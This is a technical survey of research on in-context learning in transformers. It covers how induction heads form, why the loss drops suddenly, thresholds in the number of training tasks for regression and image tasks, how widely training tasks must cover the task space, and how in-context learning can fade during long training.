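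Their other experiments test whether in-context learning depends on how hard the labels are to memorise. In ordinary bursty sequences with 200, 400 or 600 characters, the transformer did not learn from context, but it did with more characters. The researchers then randomly changed the label of the query's character in 20% of sequences, and in-context learning appeared even with 200 characters. In bursty sequences, however, they also changed the label in the context, so the model could get the new label from the context but not from its weights. Like the experiment with several labels per character, this change directly rewards using the context as well as making memorising harder.

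In a cleaner test, reported in the first version of the paper, Bratulić and colleagues changed labels only in sequences whose context did not contain the query's character. The wrong labels disrupted memorising, and nothing in the context could correct them. With 600 characters, more wrong labels still led to better in-context learning and worse in-weights learning. This supports the explanation based on difficulty, although results varied considerably between runs when memorising was easy.

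The same account also reinterprets the experiments with more characters. Chan and colleagues emphasise that each character becomes rare, while Bratulić and colleagues emphasise that the labels become harder to memorise. Adding characters does both and increases the number of possible answers, so the results alone don't establish which interpretation is right. Memorising is slower even after equal numbers of encounters, which suggests that rarity is only part of the difficulty.

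The evidence is weakest for recordings of the brain's electrical activity, the hardest data in the study. Bratulić and colleagues trained networks to identify which movement a person was imagining, then tested them on a collection of recordings absent from training, where guessing would give 33% accuracy. With bursty sequences alone, accuracy stayed at about 33% on all three test collections. Changing labels raised it to between 35% and 39%, and adding exact copies as well raised it to 38%, 40% and 48%. The copies helped in every case, but two of the three gains over chance were small. The researchers did not test copies without changed labels, so it is unclear whether copies alone would be enough.

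Exact copies may help because in-context learning requires the network both to link each image to the label that follows it and to find the images that match the query. Neither operation reduces the loss much without the other, so training may fail to develop either. An exact copy is very easy to match, so the network can benefit from linking images to labels before it has learned to recognise different images of the same character.

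## How training builds circuits that read the context

The two operations, linking each item to its label and matching the query to an earlier item, form a circuit called an *induction head*. The way they depend on each other explains why in-context learning often appears suddenly after a long period of little progress, and why some data produce it sooner.

### An induction head at work

Suppose a transformer reads "A 1, B 0, A ?" and has to label the second A. Each position receives information only from earlier positions, so the first A's position contains nothing about the 1 after it, and matching the second A to the first doesn't retrieve the label. The 1's position contains the label, but at first it has nothing in common with the second A.

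The first attention layer solves this problem. Each position attends to the previous position and copies that position's token into an unused part of its own representation.

| Position | Token | Contents after the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | 1 | 1, preceded by A |
| 3 | B | B, preceded by 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0, preceded by B |
| 5 | A | A, preceded by 0 |

The second layer compares the final A with the "preceded by" entries. Only position 2 matches, so it receives nearly all the attention, and the layer copies its token, 1, to the final position. The output layer then predicts 1. The same steps work for tokens that never appeared together in training.

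### Why the loss drops suddenly

In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) simplified the Omniglot experiments of Chan and colleagues enough to follow this circuit as it formed. Reddy replaced the images with points scattered around class centres in a 63-dimensional space and gave each class one of 32 permanent labels. Each sequence contained eight labelled points and a query. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small feedforward classifier.

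This network reproduced the effects of burstiness, the number of classes and variation within a class. A Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1 again produced both memorising and in-context learning. Reddy suggests that the network learns the two strategies independently, at different speeds, until one of them has removed most of the error. Extra classes slow memorising, and burstiness speeds up in-context learning.

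Reddy's network always ended up memorising if some of the sequences were not bursty, whereas the larger transformers in Chan and colleagues' original study learned from context when 10% were not.

To study the sudden improvement, Reddy added sequences with new classes and random labels, which made in-context learning faster and more reliable. Four progress measures tracked what changed inside the network:

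- how much each token attends to the previous one in the first layer
- how much the query attends to the correct label in the second layer
- how much the query attends to all the labels in the context
- how often the network predicts a label that is in the context

The last two measures rose slowly at first, as the network learned to guess among the eight labels in the context instead of all 32, which raises accuracy from about 3% to 12.5%. The first two then rose together when accuracy jumped. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes the same sequence in another small transformer, which first chose at random between the two labels in the context and then suddenly reached 99.99% accuracy. Cutting the direct connection from the first layer's heads to the output lowered accuracy only to 99.98%, as one would expect if the first layer's job is to prepare information for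 the second.

Reddy explains the jump with a model that has only three adjustable numbers. Let b be the strength of the first layer's attention to the previous token, m the strength of matching in the second layer, and s how strongly the output layer favours the labels it receives. With N pairs in the context, the correct label's matching score x and its share of the query's attention a are

x = m e^b / (e^b + N) and a = e^x / (e^x + 2N)

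With M possible labels, the loss is

loss = log[ 1 + (N − 1)e^(−u) + (M − N)e^(−v) ]

where u = s(e^x − 1)/(e^x + 2N) is the correct label's lead over the others in the context, and v = s e^x/(e^x + 2N) is its lead over labels that are absent.

All three numbers start at zero. At first, changing b or m has no effect on the loss, because the output layer does not yet use what attention retrieves. Only s can improve. As it grows, the network rules out labels that are absent from the context, and the loss falls from log 32, or 3.47, towards log 8, or 2.08. It can't fall further while x is zero, because the network still gives every label in the context the same probability.

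Once s is above zero, stronger matching begins to help a little. Even an untrained first layer gives each label a weak trace of its item, since it spreads attention evenly and the item gets a share. Once m has grown, increasing b makes a large difference. These are the values for eight pairs:

| b | A label's attention to its own item | Query's attention to the correct label, m = 0 | Query's attention to the correct label, m = 6 |
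|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 6% | 11% |
| 1 | 25% | 6% | 22% |
| 2 | 48% | 6% | 53% |
| 3 | 72% | 6% | 82% |
| 5 | 95% | 6% | 95% |

The first layer's improvement helps only when matching is present. Each gain in one layer then increases the benefit of a gain in the other, and the loss drops steeply.

The model implies that guessing among the context's labels helps the circuit to form, because this guessing trains the output layer first. Reddy tested this by using only eight labels and including all of them in every sequence, which left no absent labels to rule out. Only two of six runs reached the in-context solution, and the other four settled on a poorer one. The equations are a simplified description fitted to the behaviour of a small network. They leave out the randomness of training and any overlap between the vectors that represent different items.

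### Longer contexts and larger vocabularies

The same dependence between parts of a network can arise with a single attention layer. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which a network receives T random vectors of d numbers each and must output a fixed linear transformation of one of them. The network has to learn both the transformation and which vector to attend to. Attention that concentrates on a few positions is called sparse.

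Attention starts out uniform, so the relevant vector makes up only 1/T of what the network retrieves, and the weights for the transformation improve slowly. Until they have improved, attending to the right vector doesn't reduce the error. Better weights then strengthen the signal for attention, and better attention strengthens the signal for the weights. If the relevant vector appears B times, the time needed to reduce the loss by a fraction ε is approximately

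t ≈ (T√d / 2B) ln(2εT√d / B)

Zucchet and colleagues derived this formula for a toy model with uniform attention and weights that start at zero, trained in infinitesimally small steps. Simulations of the toy model matched it closely. In two-layer transformers trained with the standard Adam optimiser, the length of the plateau was instead roughly proportional to d^1.29 (T/B)^0.80. The theory therefore predicted which properties of the data would slow learning, but not by how much.

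A second experiment required an induction head. Each sequence paired tokens at random and ended with one of the first members, and a four-layer transformer had to give its partner. With V tokens in the vocabulary and P pairs in the context, the number of training steps before the ability appeared was

steps ≈ 0.55 V^0.79 P^2.25

Doubling the vocabulary therefore multiplied the number of steps needed by about 1.7, and doubling the number of pairs multiplied it by almost five. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the exponent for pairs is so high because the network must learn two sparse attention patterns that depend on each other.

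A proof supports this idea for a simpler network. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a network with two attention layers to find an item's label among N pairs. They proved that 19 numbers are enough to describe all the weights throughout training if the weights start at zero, the data have no preferred direction, and every update uses the whole data distribution. The network has 114,688 weights when items and labels are vectors of 64 numbers.

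In their experiments, only three of the 19 numbers grew large, and they corresponded to the same three components as in Reddy's model. An induction head formed just as well, and slightly faster, when the researchers held the other 16 at zero. They then proved that when only these three can change, the output layer always develops first, then matching, then attention to the previous item. The output layer develops in time proportional to N, and the whole circuit in time proportional to N².

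The exponent is 2 because the signal for matching is the product of two fractions, each about 1/N. The first is the correct label's share of the second layer's initial output, and the second is the item's share of what the first layer attaches to that label. This second proof also assumes that all input vectors are at right angles to one another and that the query always refers to the last pair. The exponent is close to the 2.25 that Zucchet and colleagues measured, but their networks violated several of these assumptions, so the agreement could be partly a coincidence.

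In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) extended the first proof to a wider class of tasks, including chains of several lookups. They proved that if a network's weights start in a particular low-dimensional region, they stay there during training. Their evidence that the weights of other networks move towards that region is experimental.

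### What repetition does

The formula for the plateau also explains why burstiness speeds up in-context learning. If the relevant item appears B times in a context, uniform attention gives it B times the weight, so the first useful signal is B times as strong. In the paired-token experiment, Zucchet and colleagues found that repetition within the context made in-context learning appear up to four times sooner, even when they tested the network on sequences without repetition.

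Repeating the same item across different sequences also shortened the plateau, by up to a factor of two. In the vector task, Zucchet and colleagues made one particular vector the relevant one with probability p. The network learned to transform this vector first, which gave attention a useful signal before the network could handle the others. According to their theory, the plateau shortens by a factor of √(p²d + (1 − p)²), where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 256 and p = 0.1, this factor is about 1.8.

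Too much repetition encouraged shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent partner in the context without matching anything. Networks trained on highly repetitive sequences learned their training data quickly but did poorly on sequences without repetition, though some improved again much later.

Greater diversity therefore makes an induction head more useful but harder to learn. With a large vocabulary and few repeats, stored answers and shortcuts cover less of the data, so a general procedure is more useful. But the same conditions weaken the signal for learning that procedure, and a training run that ends too soon may not produce it. Zucchet and colleagues found that low diversity helped for a limited time, but high diversity was better in the long run. They suggest that controlling diversity during training could be useful, but this needs testing on larger models and more realistic data.

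### Two circuits for the same task

Some kinds of diversity do not delay the induction head. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) varied the number of training tasks and left the vocabulary and context length unchanged. Each task was a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The researchers drew a fixed set of K ten-state chains and trained a transformer with two attention layers and two feedforward layers to predict the next state.

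Early in training, the network used only the overall frequency of each state in the sequence. When trained on many chains, it then developed a general solution, an induction head that averages over several matches. If state 7 has followed state 3 six times out of ten, the circuit predicts state 7 after state 3 with a probability of about 60%.

With few chains, the network developed a circuit that Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. Its first layers encode each pair of neighbouring states, its second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence, and the last feedforward layer uses the average to retrieve a stored chain:

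φ_n = (1/n) Σ_i λ(s_{i−1}, s_i) and prediction = ψ(s_n, φ_n)

Here s_i is the state at position i, λ is the code for a pair, φ_n is the average, called the task vector, and ψ is the final step that combines the task vector with the current state. To test this account, the researchers took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain. This specialised solution needs less context than an induction head to identify a familiar chain, but it fails on new ones.

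Which circuit formed first depended on the number of chains. Storing the chains took longer as their number increased, whereas forming an induction head took about the same time for any number above a threshold of roughly 94. Near the threshold, among 64 runs that differed only in their random seeds, some formed an induction head early and the rest had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

Gibson and colleagues also changed the two learning speeds directly. Slowing learning in the induction circuit about doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by telling the network which chain had generated each sequence raised it tenfold. Because they intervened on the learning process, these results are stronger evidence for a race than the threshold alone.

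A second threshold, at about 7,000 chains, seems to depend on how many chains the network can store. Below it, the network can eventually replace the induction head with stored chains. The researchers estimated this threshold by extrapolation, and a second method gave about 5,000. In a reduced model of the task recognition head, removing one hidden layer from the part that retrieves the chains lowered the corresponding threshold tenfold. The same model could predict new chains if it trained on enough chains and its task vector was large enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities. A task vector therefore doesn't prove that a network has only memorised its tasks.

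Extra chains don't dilute the signal for the induction head, because the number of states and the length of the context stay the same. Longer sequences delayed its formation, but much less than in the network that Muşat and colleagues studied. Gibson and colleagues calculated that the formation time grows roughly as N/log N for a sequence of length N, so doubling the length from 256 to 512 makes formation take about 1.8 times as long instead of four times. A likely reason is that each of the ten states recurs throughout a longer sequence, while in Muşat and colleagues' task only one pair contains the answer, however many pairs there are.

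Their calculation also shows how a network gets off the plateau when neither half of the circuit yet helps the other much. On average over the training chains, a state is slightly more likely than chance to reappear two steps later, which weakly pushes the first layer to attend to the previous state. A similar weak correlation encourages matching. When the researchers removed the first correlation by redrawing the second-to-last state, attention to the previous state grew more slowly at first, as the theory predicted. The N/log N rule held in a transformer with simple optimisation and without its first feedforward layer, but more sophisticated optimisers and ways of encoding position had effects that the theory doesn't capture.

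### Induction heads in larger models

Most evidence from larger models concerns whether they contain induction heads and depend on them. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) summarises two earlier studies. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads appeared early in training, as models became better at using context, and that removing or altering them impaired this ability. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues removed up to 70% of the attention heads from OPT-66B, a language model with 66 billion weights, with little loss of performance on a range of tasks. The heads that mattered most for in-context learning overlapped only partly with those that behaved like induction heads.

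The 2024 paper removes induction heads and measures accuracy on few-shot tasks, which is a more direct test of their importance than the loss measure that Olsson and colleagues used. Such tests don't show how the number of training tasks or the context length affected when the heads formed. The formulas and thresholds for that timing come from small networks trained on artificial data, and Reddy cautions that larger models may use other mechanisms.

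## How many training tasks are needed, and how widely they must be spread

In Gibson and colleagues' experiments, a transformer trained on a few Markov chains memorized them, while one trained on many chains could also predict new ones. How many tasks a network needs depends partly on what counts as a new task, because a network may handle new tasks from the population it trained on but fail on more distant ones. Linear regression is a good setting for studying both cases because researchers can calculate the best predictions for a fixed list of training tasks and for the whole population they were drawn from, then check which a trained network's predictions resemble.

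### Two estimators

In linear regression, each task is a hidden list of numbers w, the task vector. Each example pairs an input x, which is also a list of numbers, with an output

y = w · x + noise

In one dimension, w is the slope of a line through the origin. The network reads several examples of one task and has to predict y for another x, so it needs to estimate w.

Suppose that training used M task vectors equally often and that the noise has variance σ². The lowest possible squared error on these tasks comes from the estimate

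ŵ = Σ_i p_i w_i, with p_i ∝ exp( −Σ_j (y_j − w_i · x_j)² / 2σ² )

When applied to regression, the posterior predictive argument gives a specialised solution that averages the stored tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the examples.

The general solution starts from the assumption that w could be any vector, with each entry drawn from a standard normal distribution. The best estimate is then ridge regression:

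ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the inputs, y is the list of outputs and I is the identity matrix. Without the σ²I term, this would be ordinary least squares. That term pulls the estimate towards zero, and has less effect as the number of examples grows.

In a one-dimensional example, the stored slopes are −1 and +1, the true slope is 0.5, and the noise variance is 0.25. The context holds two examples at x = 1 that happen to contain no noise, so both outputs are 0.5. The stored slope of +1 is off by 0.5 on each output, and the slope of −1 is off by 1.5. The exponents are therefore −1 and −9, so the slope of +1 gets about 3,000 times the weight of the other, and the weighted average is almost exactly 1. Ridge regression gives 1/(2 + 0.25), or 0.44.

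| True slope | Average of stored tasks | Its squared error at x = 1 | Ridge regression | Its squared error at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (new) | 0.999 | 0.249 | 0.44 | 0.003 |
| 1 (stored) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.89 | 0.012 |

Each estimator is better on the tasks it was built for. More examples of a new task do not help the specialised estimator, which averages the stored tasks. After ten noiseless examples, ridge regression has an error of 0.49, while the specialised estimator's error is even closer to 1.

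### A threshold in the number of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues compared trained transformers with these estimators. Their task vectors had eight dimensions, each sequence held up to 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.25. Before training, they drew M task vectors from a standard normal distribution. Every training sequence used one of these vectors with new inputs and noise. They then tested the network on the M training tasks and on fresh vectors from the same distribution. Their base model had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences.

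With up to about 64 training tasks, the network's error closely matched that of the task-averaging estimator, so the network was nearly optimal on training tasks but poor on new ones. With more tasks, its error approached that of ridge regression, and it became much more accurate than the task-averaging estimator on new tasks.

This change was gradual, so Raventós and colleagues located a threshold by doubling and then quadrupling the number of sequences per training step without adding any tasks. Each task then appears more often, which could make the network more specialised. The extra data moved the network's predictions away from ridge regression when there were between 2^10 and 2^14 tasks, but closer to it when there were 2^15 or more. The threshold therefore lies between 2^14 (16,384) and 2^15 (32,768) tasks. Doubling the number of training steps instead gave the same result.

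In-context learning of new tasks begins well below this threshold. Below the threshold, however, further data from the same training tasks harms performance on new tasks, while above it, further data improves performance. The researchers also tested task vectors halfway between two training vectors. On these, a network trained on 32 tasks did as badly as the task-averaging estimator. One trained on 1,024 tasks did better than that estimator but worse than ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression.

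A smaller transformer with four layers had a lower threshold, between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks, and eight times as much data did not change it. Adding layers to this network or widening its internal vectors raised the threshold, although widening the base model's vectors made no difference. Weight decay, which pulls all the weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold. These results suggest that a network needs fewer tasks to generalise when it has less capacity to store them. However, the small model was less accurate overall than the base model despite its lower threshold, and stronger weight decay also made performance worse.

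### Missing the minimum of the training loss

The task-averaging estimator minimises the expected training loss. Normally distributed noise could turn the outputs of a stored task into those of any other task, so the training loss determines a best answer for every possible context. A network that fully minimised this loss would therefore give the task-averaging answer everywhere, including a slope of 1 where the true slope is 0.5. A network that succeeds on new tasks must miss that minimum. This is possible in practice because contexts that look like new tasks are so improbable during training that they contribute almost nothing to the loss.

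Storing the training tasks too imprecisely to tell them apart can't fully explain the transformer's success on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing each stored task in the estimator with a small cloud of possible tasks, choosing the cloud width that gave the best results on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this modified estimator.

The weights provide further evidence that networks above the threshold found a different solution from those below it. The researchers averaged the weights of small networks trained on a finite list of tasks with those of networks that had received a new task in every sequence. When the list contained about 2^13 tasks or more, the averaged network's loss was almost as low as that of the two originals. With shorter lists it was much higher, which suggests that the two original networks had found different kinds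 of solution.

When the researchers drew the task vectors from a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values than a normal one, networks trained on enough tasks learned the best estimator for that distribution rather than defaulting to ridge regression. They had generalised from a finite list of tasks to the distribution the tasks came from. Whether a network keeps such a solution under much longer training depends on how the preferred solution changes as data accumulate, but the small model's threshold did not change when the researchers trained it for four times as long.

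### Why the number grows with dimension

The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, from about 2^14 tasks at 8 dimensions to 2^15 at 16 and 2^16 at 32. The task-averaging estimator requires much faster growth, because its list of stored tasks must grow exponentially with the number of dimensions for every new task to lie close to one of them. With about a million training tasks, that estimator moved further from ridge regression as the dimensions increased, while the transformer stayed close to ridge regression.

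Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived a proportional rule for a simplified network. It has a single layer of linear attention, which compares positions as ordinary attention does but omits the step that turns the scores into shares of a total. Apart from one minor term, its prediction is

ŷ = x_new · Γ · (1/ℓ) Σ_i y_i x_i

Here ℓ is the number of examples, d is the number of dimensions, and Γ is a d × d matrix of trained weights. The sum scales each input by its output, so it points roughly in the direction of w, with some distortion from how the inputs are spread. Γ can correct this distortion, and the same correction works for every task.

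In her summary of this research, Letey gives a formula for the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. It applies when there are many training sequences and the contexts are long. With k training tasks and noise of variance ρ, the gap is

gap = (1 + ρ/(1 + ρ)) (1 − k/d) if k < d, and 0 if k > d

The gap closes when the number of tasks, k, reaches the number of dimensions, d. Without noise, the gap is 1 − k/d. In 100 dimensions, 25 random task vectors cover 25 independent directions, and training does not reward the network for responding to the other 75. Given a new task, the network recovers the quarter of the task vector that lies in the covered directions and misses the rest. With 100 tasks, the task vectors cover every direction.

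According to the theory, the context length must also grow in proportion to d, and the number of training sequences in proportion to d², since Γ has about d² weights to fit. As the number of sequences increases, the error on new tasks falls, rises and then falls again. This pattern, called double descent, arises because the theory assumes the network fits its training data exactly.

Lu and colleagues found the same scaling with dimension in full transformers, which agrees with the earlier experiments, but the predicted and measured thresholds are far apart. In eight dimensions, the theory predicts a transition at 8 tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues' base model was still specialised at 64 and had its threshold above 16,000. One reason is that the theory's transition marks the closing of a gap, while the experimental threshold marks a change in the effect of more data. Another reason is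 that the models differ in capacity. In eight dimensions, Γ has only about 64 weights, enough to record which directions the tasks occupy but not to store thousands of separate tasks. A transformer with eight layers can continue storing tasks long after they cover every direction. Letey reports that the gap also closes quickly in transformers with ordinary attention, so the size of the network and the details of its training probably matter too. The theory is therefore better at explaining why the required number of tasks grows with dimension than at predicting that number for a particular transformer.

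### From memorising to learning with images

Image classification also required thousands of tasks. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made many tasks out of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the images with a random linear transformation and reassigned the ten labels at random. A transformer read a sequence of labelled images from one task and had to label each new image. They held its weights fixed and measured how much its accuracy rose between the first image and the last.

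With few training tasks, the network labelled images from those tasks correctly from the start, and the examples did not improve its accuracy. With more tasks, its accuracy rose as it saw more examples in the sequence, but only on training tasks, because it was using the examples to identify which stored task they came from. With at least 8,192 (2^13) tasks, its accuracy also rose on new scramblings of the digits and on scrambled pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a separate dataset.

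The first of these phases, in which the network needs no examples, could not occur in the regression experiments. Regression inputs look alike in every task, so an input without its output gives no information about w. But each scrambling leaves its own pattern on the images, so a single image can be enough to identify the task. A feedforward classifier that saw one image at a time could also fit many tasks, and the number it could fit grew in proportion to its size.

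The learned procedure transferred well to some images and poorly to others. After 99 examples, a network trained on digits correctly labelled 73.7% of newly scrambled digits, 62.2% of clothing pictures and 19.4% of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Random guessing would get 10% right. Ordinary gradient descent on the same number of examples reached 70.3%, 50.8% and 14.8%, so the photographs were hard to learn from so few examples with either method.

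Kirsch and colleagues found that generalisation required a large network as well as many tasks, whereas in the regression experiments a larger network needed more tasks before it generalised. Both findings make sense if a network needs a minimum capacity to carry out the general procedure and extra capacity mainly helps it store tasks. Learning to classify scrambled images is probably harder than ridge regression in eight dimensions, so the smallest image networks may have lacked the capacity for it.

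### How much of the task space training must cover

In the regression experiments, the new tasks came from the same population as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) left part of the population out of training. Every task vector had ten dimensions and a length of 1, so the possible tasks formed the surface of a sphere. Training tasks came from a cap, meaning all vectors within an angle φ of a fixed pole. A 90° cap is half of the sphere, and a 180° cap is all of it. Each training sequence used a new task from the cap, so the number of tasks was practically unlimited. The researchers then gave the network 50 examples of tasks at every angle from the pole.

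Networks trained on narrow caps did well inside the cap and worse outside it. With caps of about 120° or more, the error was low everywhere, even near the opposite pole. Adding noise with a variance of 0.25 to the examples moved this transition to about 135°.

The transition stayed near 120° in both three and ten dimensions, although a 120° cap contains 75% of the sphere in three dimensions and about 94% in ten. The share is larger in ten dimensions because most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator. The angle therefore predicted generalisation better than the share of tasks covered. The number of layers did not affect the transition angle either.

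These networks also departed from the best predictor for their training tasks. At 175° from the pole, the nearest task in a 120° cap is 55° away. Given many nearly noiseless examples, the best predictor for the cap would converge to roughly that task, because it rules out all tasks outside the cap. Its squared error would be about 0.85, hardly better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. Inside the cap, however, specialised networks had an advantage when given only a few examples. Those trained on caps of up to about 90° beat ordinary least squares, because they had learned roughly where the tasks lie.

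The 120° figure is specific to this kind of task. In a classification version, the transition came at about 135°. When each task was a small nonlinear network, it came at about 60° or 135°, depending on how the researchers chose that network's parameters.

Goddard and colleagues next limited the number of tasks, training 480 networks, each on 4 to 2,048 tasks from a cap of one of twelve sizes. They counted a network as successful if its error was below 1% of the largest possible error.

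| Training tasks | New tasks near the pole | Tasks near the opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Too few for the size of the cap | Failure | Failure |
| Enough tasks, narrow cap | Success | Failure |
| Enough tasks, wide cap | Success | Success |

The number of tasks that was enough for a narrow cap could be too few for a wide one, probably because tasks in the wide cap lay further apart. Spreading the same number of tasks more widely can therefore make a network worse even at tasks from the region it trained on.

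Networks trained on wide caps succeeded with at most 2,048 tasks, far fewer than the threshold in the earlier experiments. But the two results use different criteria. Goddard and colleagues counted low error after about 7.4 million training sequences as success, whereas the earlier threshold depended on how performance changed with more data. A number of tasks that meets one criterion may not meet the other.

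### Alignment between training and test tasks

Training tasks can also cover every direction but vary much more in some than in others. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, extended the theory of linear attention to this case. They describe the training tasks by a covariance matrix C_train, which records how much the task vectors vary in each direction, and the test tasks by C_test. Part of the error depends on how well the two match:

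e_misalign = (1/d) tr( C_test K )

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix K depends on the number of tasks and training sequences, the context length, the noise and C_train. It is large in directions where the training tasks varied little, so the error is high if the test tasks vary mainly in those directions.

A rough version replaces K with the inverse of C_train. Suppose the training tasks vary in two directions, with a variance of 1.8 in one and 0.2 in the other.

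| Variance of test tasks in the two directions | Rough misalignment |
|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 0.56 |
| 1.8 and 0.2 | 1 |
| 0 and 2 | 5 |

The easiest test tasks all lie in the strongest training direction and are easier than tasks from the training distribution. Letey and colleagues prove the same result for the full measure when the number of training sequences exceeds d².

The theory also predicts that more training tasks can make performance worse, and simulations with 120 dimensions confirmed this. The error fell as the number of training tasks grew when the test tasks matched the training tasks well, but it could rise when all the test tasks lay in a direction that was weak in training. Additional tasks probably help the network learn more accurately which directions matter in training, which misleads it on such a test.

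For a similar reason, training on the test distribution is not always best. When there are few training tasks, the network may do better if they are more concentrated in the strongest directions than the test tasks are, because it then learns a few important directions well instead of many poorly. This advantage shrinks as the number of training tasks grows. Too much concentration is harmful because the network learns too little about the remaining directions.

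Letey and colleagues checked their measure on a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention and 20-dimensional tasks. The measure's ranking of test distributions from easy to hard had a correlation of 0.99 with the transformer's errors. The rough version reached 0.96, so much of the predictive power comes from knowing which directions were strong or weak in training. Centred kernel alignment, a general measure of similarity between matrices, reached only 0.39.

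### Missing directions

A direction absent from training is the extreme case of a weak one. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, studied training tasks from several subspaces, each made up of all the combinations of a few directions. Suppose every training task uses either the first five directions or the next five. A task that combines the two groups never occurs in training, but it lies in the span of the training tasks, meaning that it can be made by adding and rescaling them. Kwon and colleagues prove that the best linear-attention network for such data predicts the combined tasks as accurately as the training tasks if the contexts are long enough.

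Outside the span, the network fails in a predictable way. If the test tasks tilt away from it by an angle θ, the error with very long contexts is

error = q sin²θ + σ²

where q is the number of dimensions in the span and σ² is the variance of the noise. Always predicting zero would give q + σ², so sin²θ is the share of the task that the network misses. With ten dimensions and a tilt of 30°, it misses a quarter. More examples in the context can't reduce this error, and neither can more training tasks from the same subspaces. A transformer with the design of GPT-2 showed the same pattern inside and outside the span. Goddard and colleagues cite another experiment in which transformers failed on test tasks at right angles to those in training.

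Kwon and colleagues also show that overlapping subspaces can shorten the plateau before in-context learning appears. They compared tasks from two overlapping subspaces with tasks from a single normal distribution over the same span. If s is the share of each subspace's dimensions that the other shares, the plateau's length changes by a factor of approximately

(1 + s) / (1 + √s)

The greatest saving is about 17%, when s is about 0.17. If four of eight dimensions overlap, the saving is about 12%. The shared directions occur in both groups of tasks, so their signal is twice as strong. The network learns them first, and the other directions follow quickly. The derivation assumes that the weights start very close to zero, and it approximates how the two sets of directions develop.

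Kwon and colleagues attribute the shorter plateau to task diversity, but both training sets have the same total variation. The overlapping subspaces concentrate more of it in the shared directions. The effect therefore resembles Zucchet and colleagues' finding that repetition speeds up learning, and it does not show that variety in general shortens the plateau.

### Where the definitions disagree

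These studies use the word diversity for different properties of the training tasks.

| Source | What diversity or coverage means | When a network should handle new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | Number of tasks drawn from one population | Best above a threshold that rises with dimension |
| Lu and colleagues | Number of tasks relative to dimensions | When there are at least as many tasks as dimensions |
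| Kirsch and colleagues | Number of tasks made from one dataset | With thousands of tasks and a large enough network |
| Goddard and colleagues | Angle of the cap, together with the number of tasks | Above about 120°, with enough tasks |
| Letey and colleagues | Number of tasks and their variance in each direction | When test tasks vary mainly in strong training directions |
| Kwon and colleagues | Subspaces that contain the training tasks | When the new tasks lie in the span |

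For a very large number of regression tasks spread evenly over all directions, every definition that applies predicts success. The predictions differ when the tasks are numerous but similar. Suppose a network trains on unlimited tasks from a 15° cap in ten dimensions and then faces a task near the opposite pole. The thresholds in the number of tasks don't cover this test, because they apply to new tasks from the training population. The cap experiments predict failure. The span criterion predicts success, since even a narrow cap contains vectors that span the whole space. The alignment measure also suggests success, because about 95% of the squared length of the training vectors lies along the axis through the two poles, and a vector and its opposite contribute equally to a covariance matrix.

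Goddard and colleagues' transformers failed this test. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the span of the training tasks explains why in-context learning can appear to generalise beyond its training distribution. The span can't explain the transition near 120°, however, because a cap of any angle already spans the whole task space. The theories also assume that the training tasks average to zero, whereas the tasks in a narrow cap all point in roughly the same direction. In the simplest linear-attention network, reversing the sign of every output in the context reverses the prediction, so a network that can solve a task can also solve its opposite. A full transformer doesn't necessarily have this symmetry, and may learn to rely on the direction its training tasks share. Training on a narrow cap together with its mirror image would remove that shared direction, and would test whether solving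 tasks far from both caps still requires such wide coverage.

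## Why in-context learning can appear early and then fade

The number and spread of the training tasks influence which solution a network learns, but the solution can also change as training continues. In *transience*, one strategy, such as in-context learning, appears during training and is later replaced by another. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found transience in a setting that had strongly favoured in-context learning, with 1,600 Omniglot characters, permanent labels and only bursty sequences. They trained the same kind of 12-layer transformer as Chan and colleagues, who had stopped after 500,000 steps, for up to 50 million steps.

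When the context gave familiar characters new, random labels, the network's accuracy peaked some time after step 500,000 and then gradually fell. Meanwhile, its accuracy on familiar characters missing from the context slowly rose. Chan and colleagues had already seen in-context learning fade when some training sequences did not contain the query's character, which is unsurprising because the network has to answer those queries from its weights. In this experiment, the network came to rely less on the context even though every training sequence contained the answer.

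The training loss fell throughout, so the disappearance of the ability could not be detected from the loss alone. Loss can keep falling even when every answer is correct. A network that gives the right label a probability of 99% has a log loss of 0.010, compared with 0.001 at 99.9%. Attention always gives some weight to every position, so a label copied from the context is mixed with traces of other positions. Singh and colleagues suggest that this imprecision leaves in-context learning with a slightly higher loss than a well-memorised label, which would favour storing labels in the network's weights in the long run.

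They also varied the data and the network:

| Change | Peak of in-context learning | Decline afterwards |
|---|---|---|
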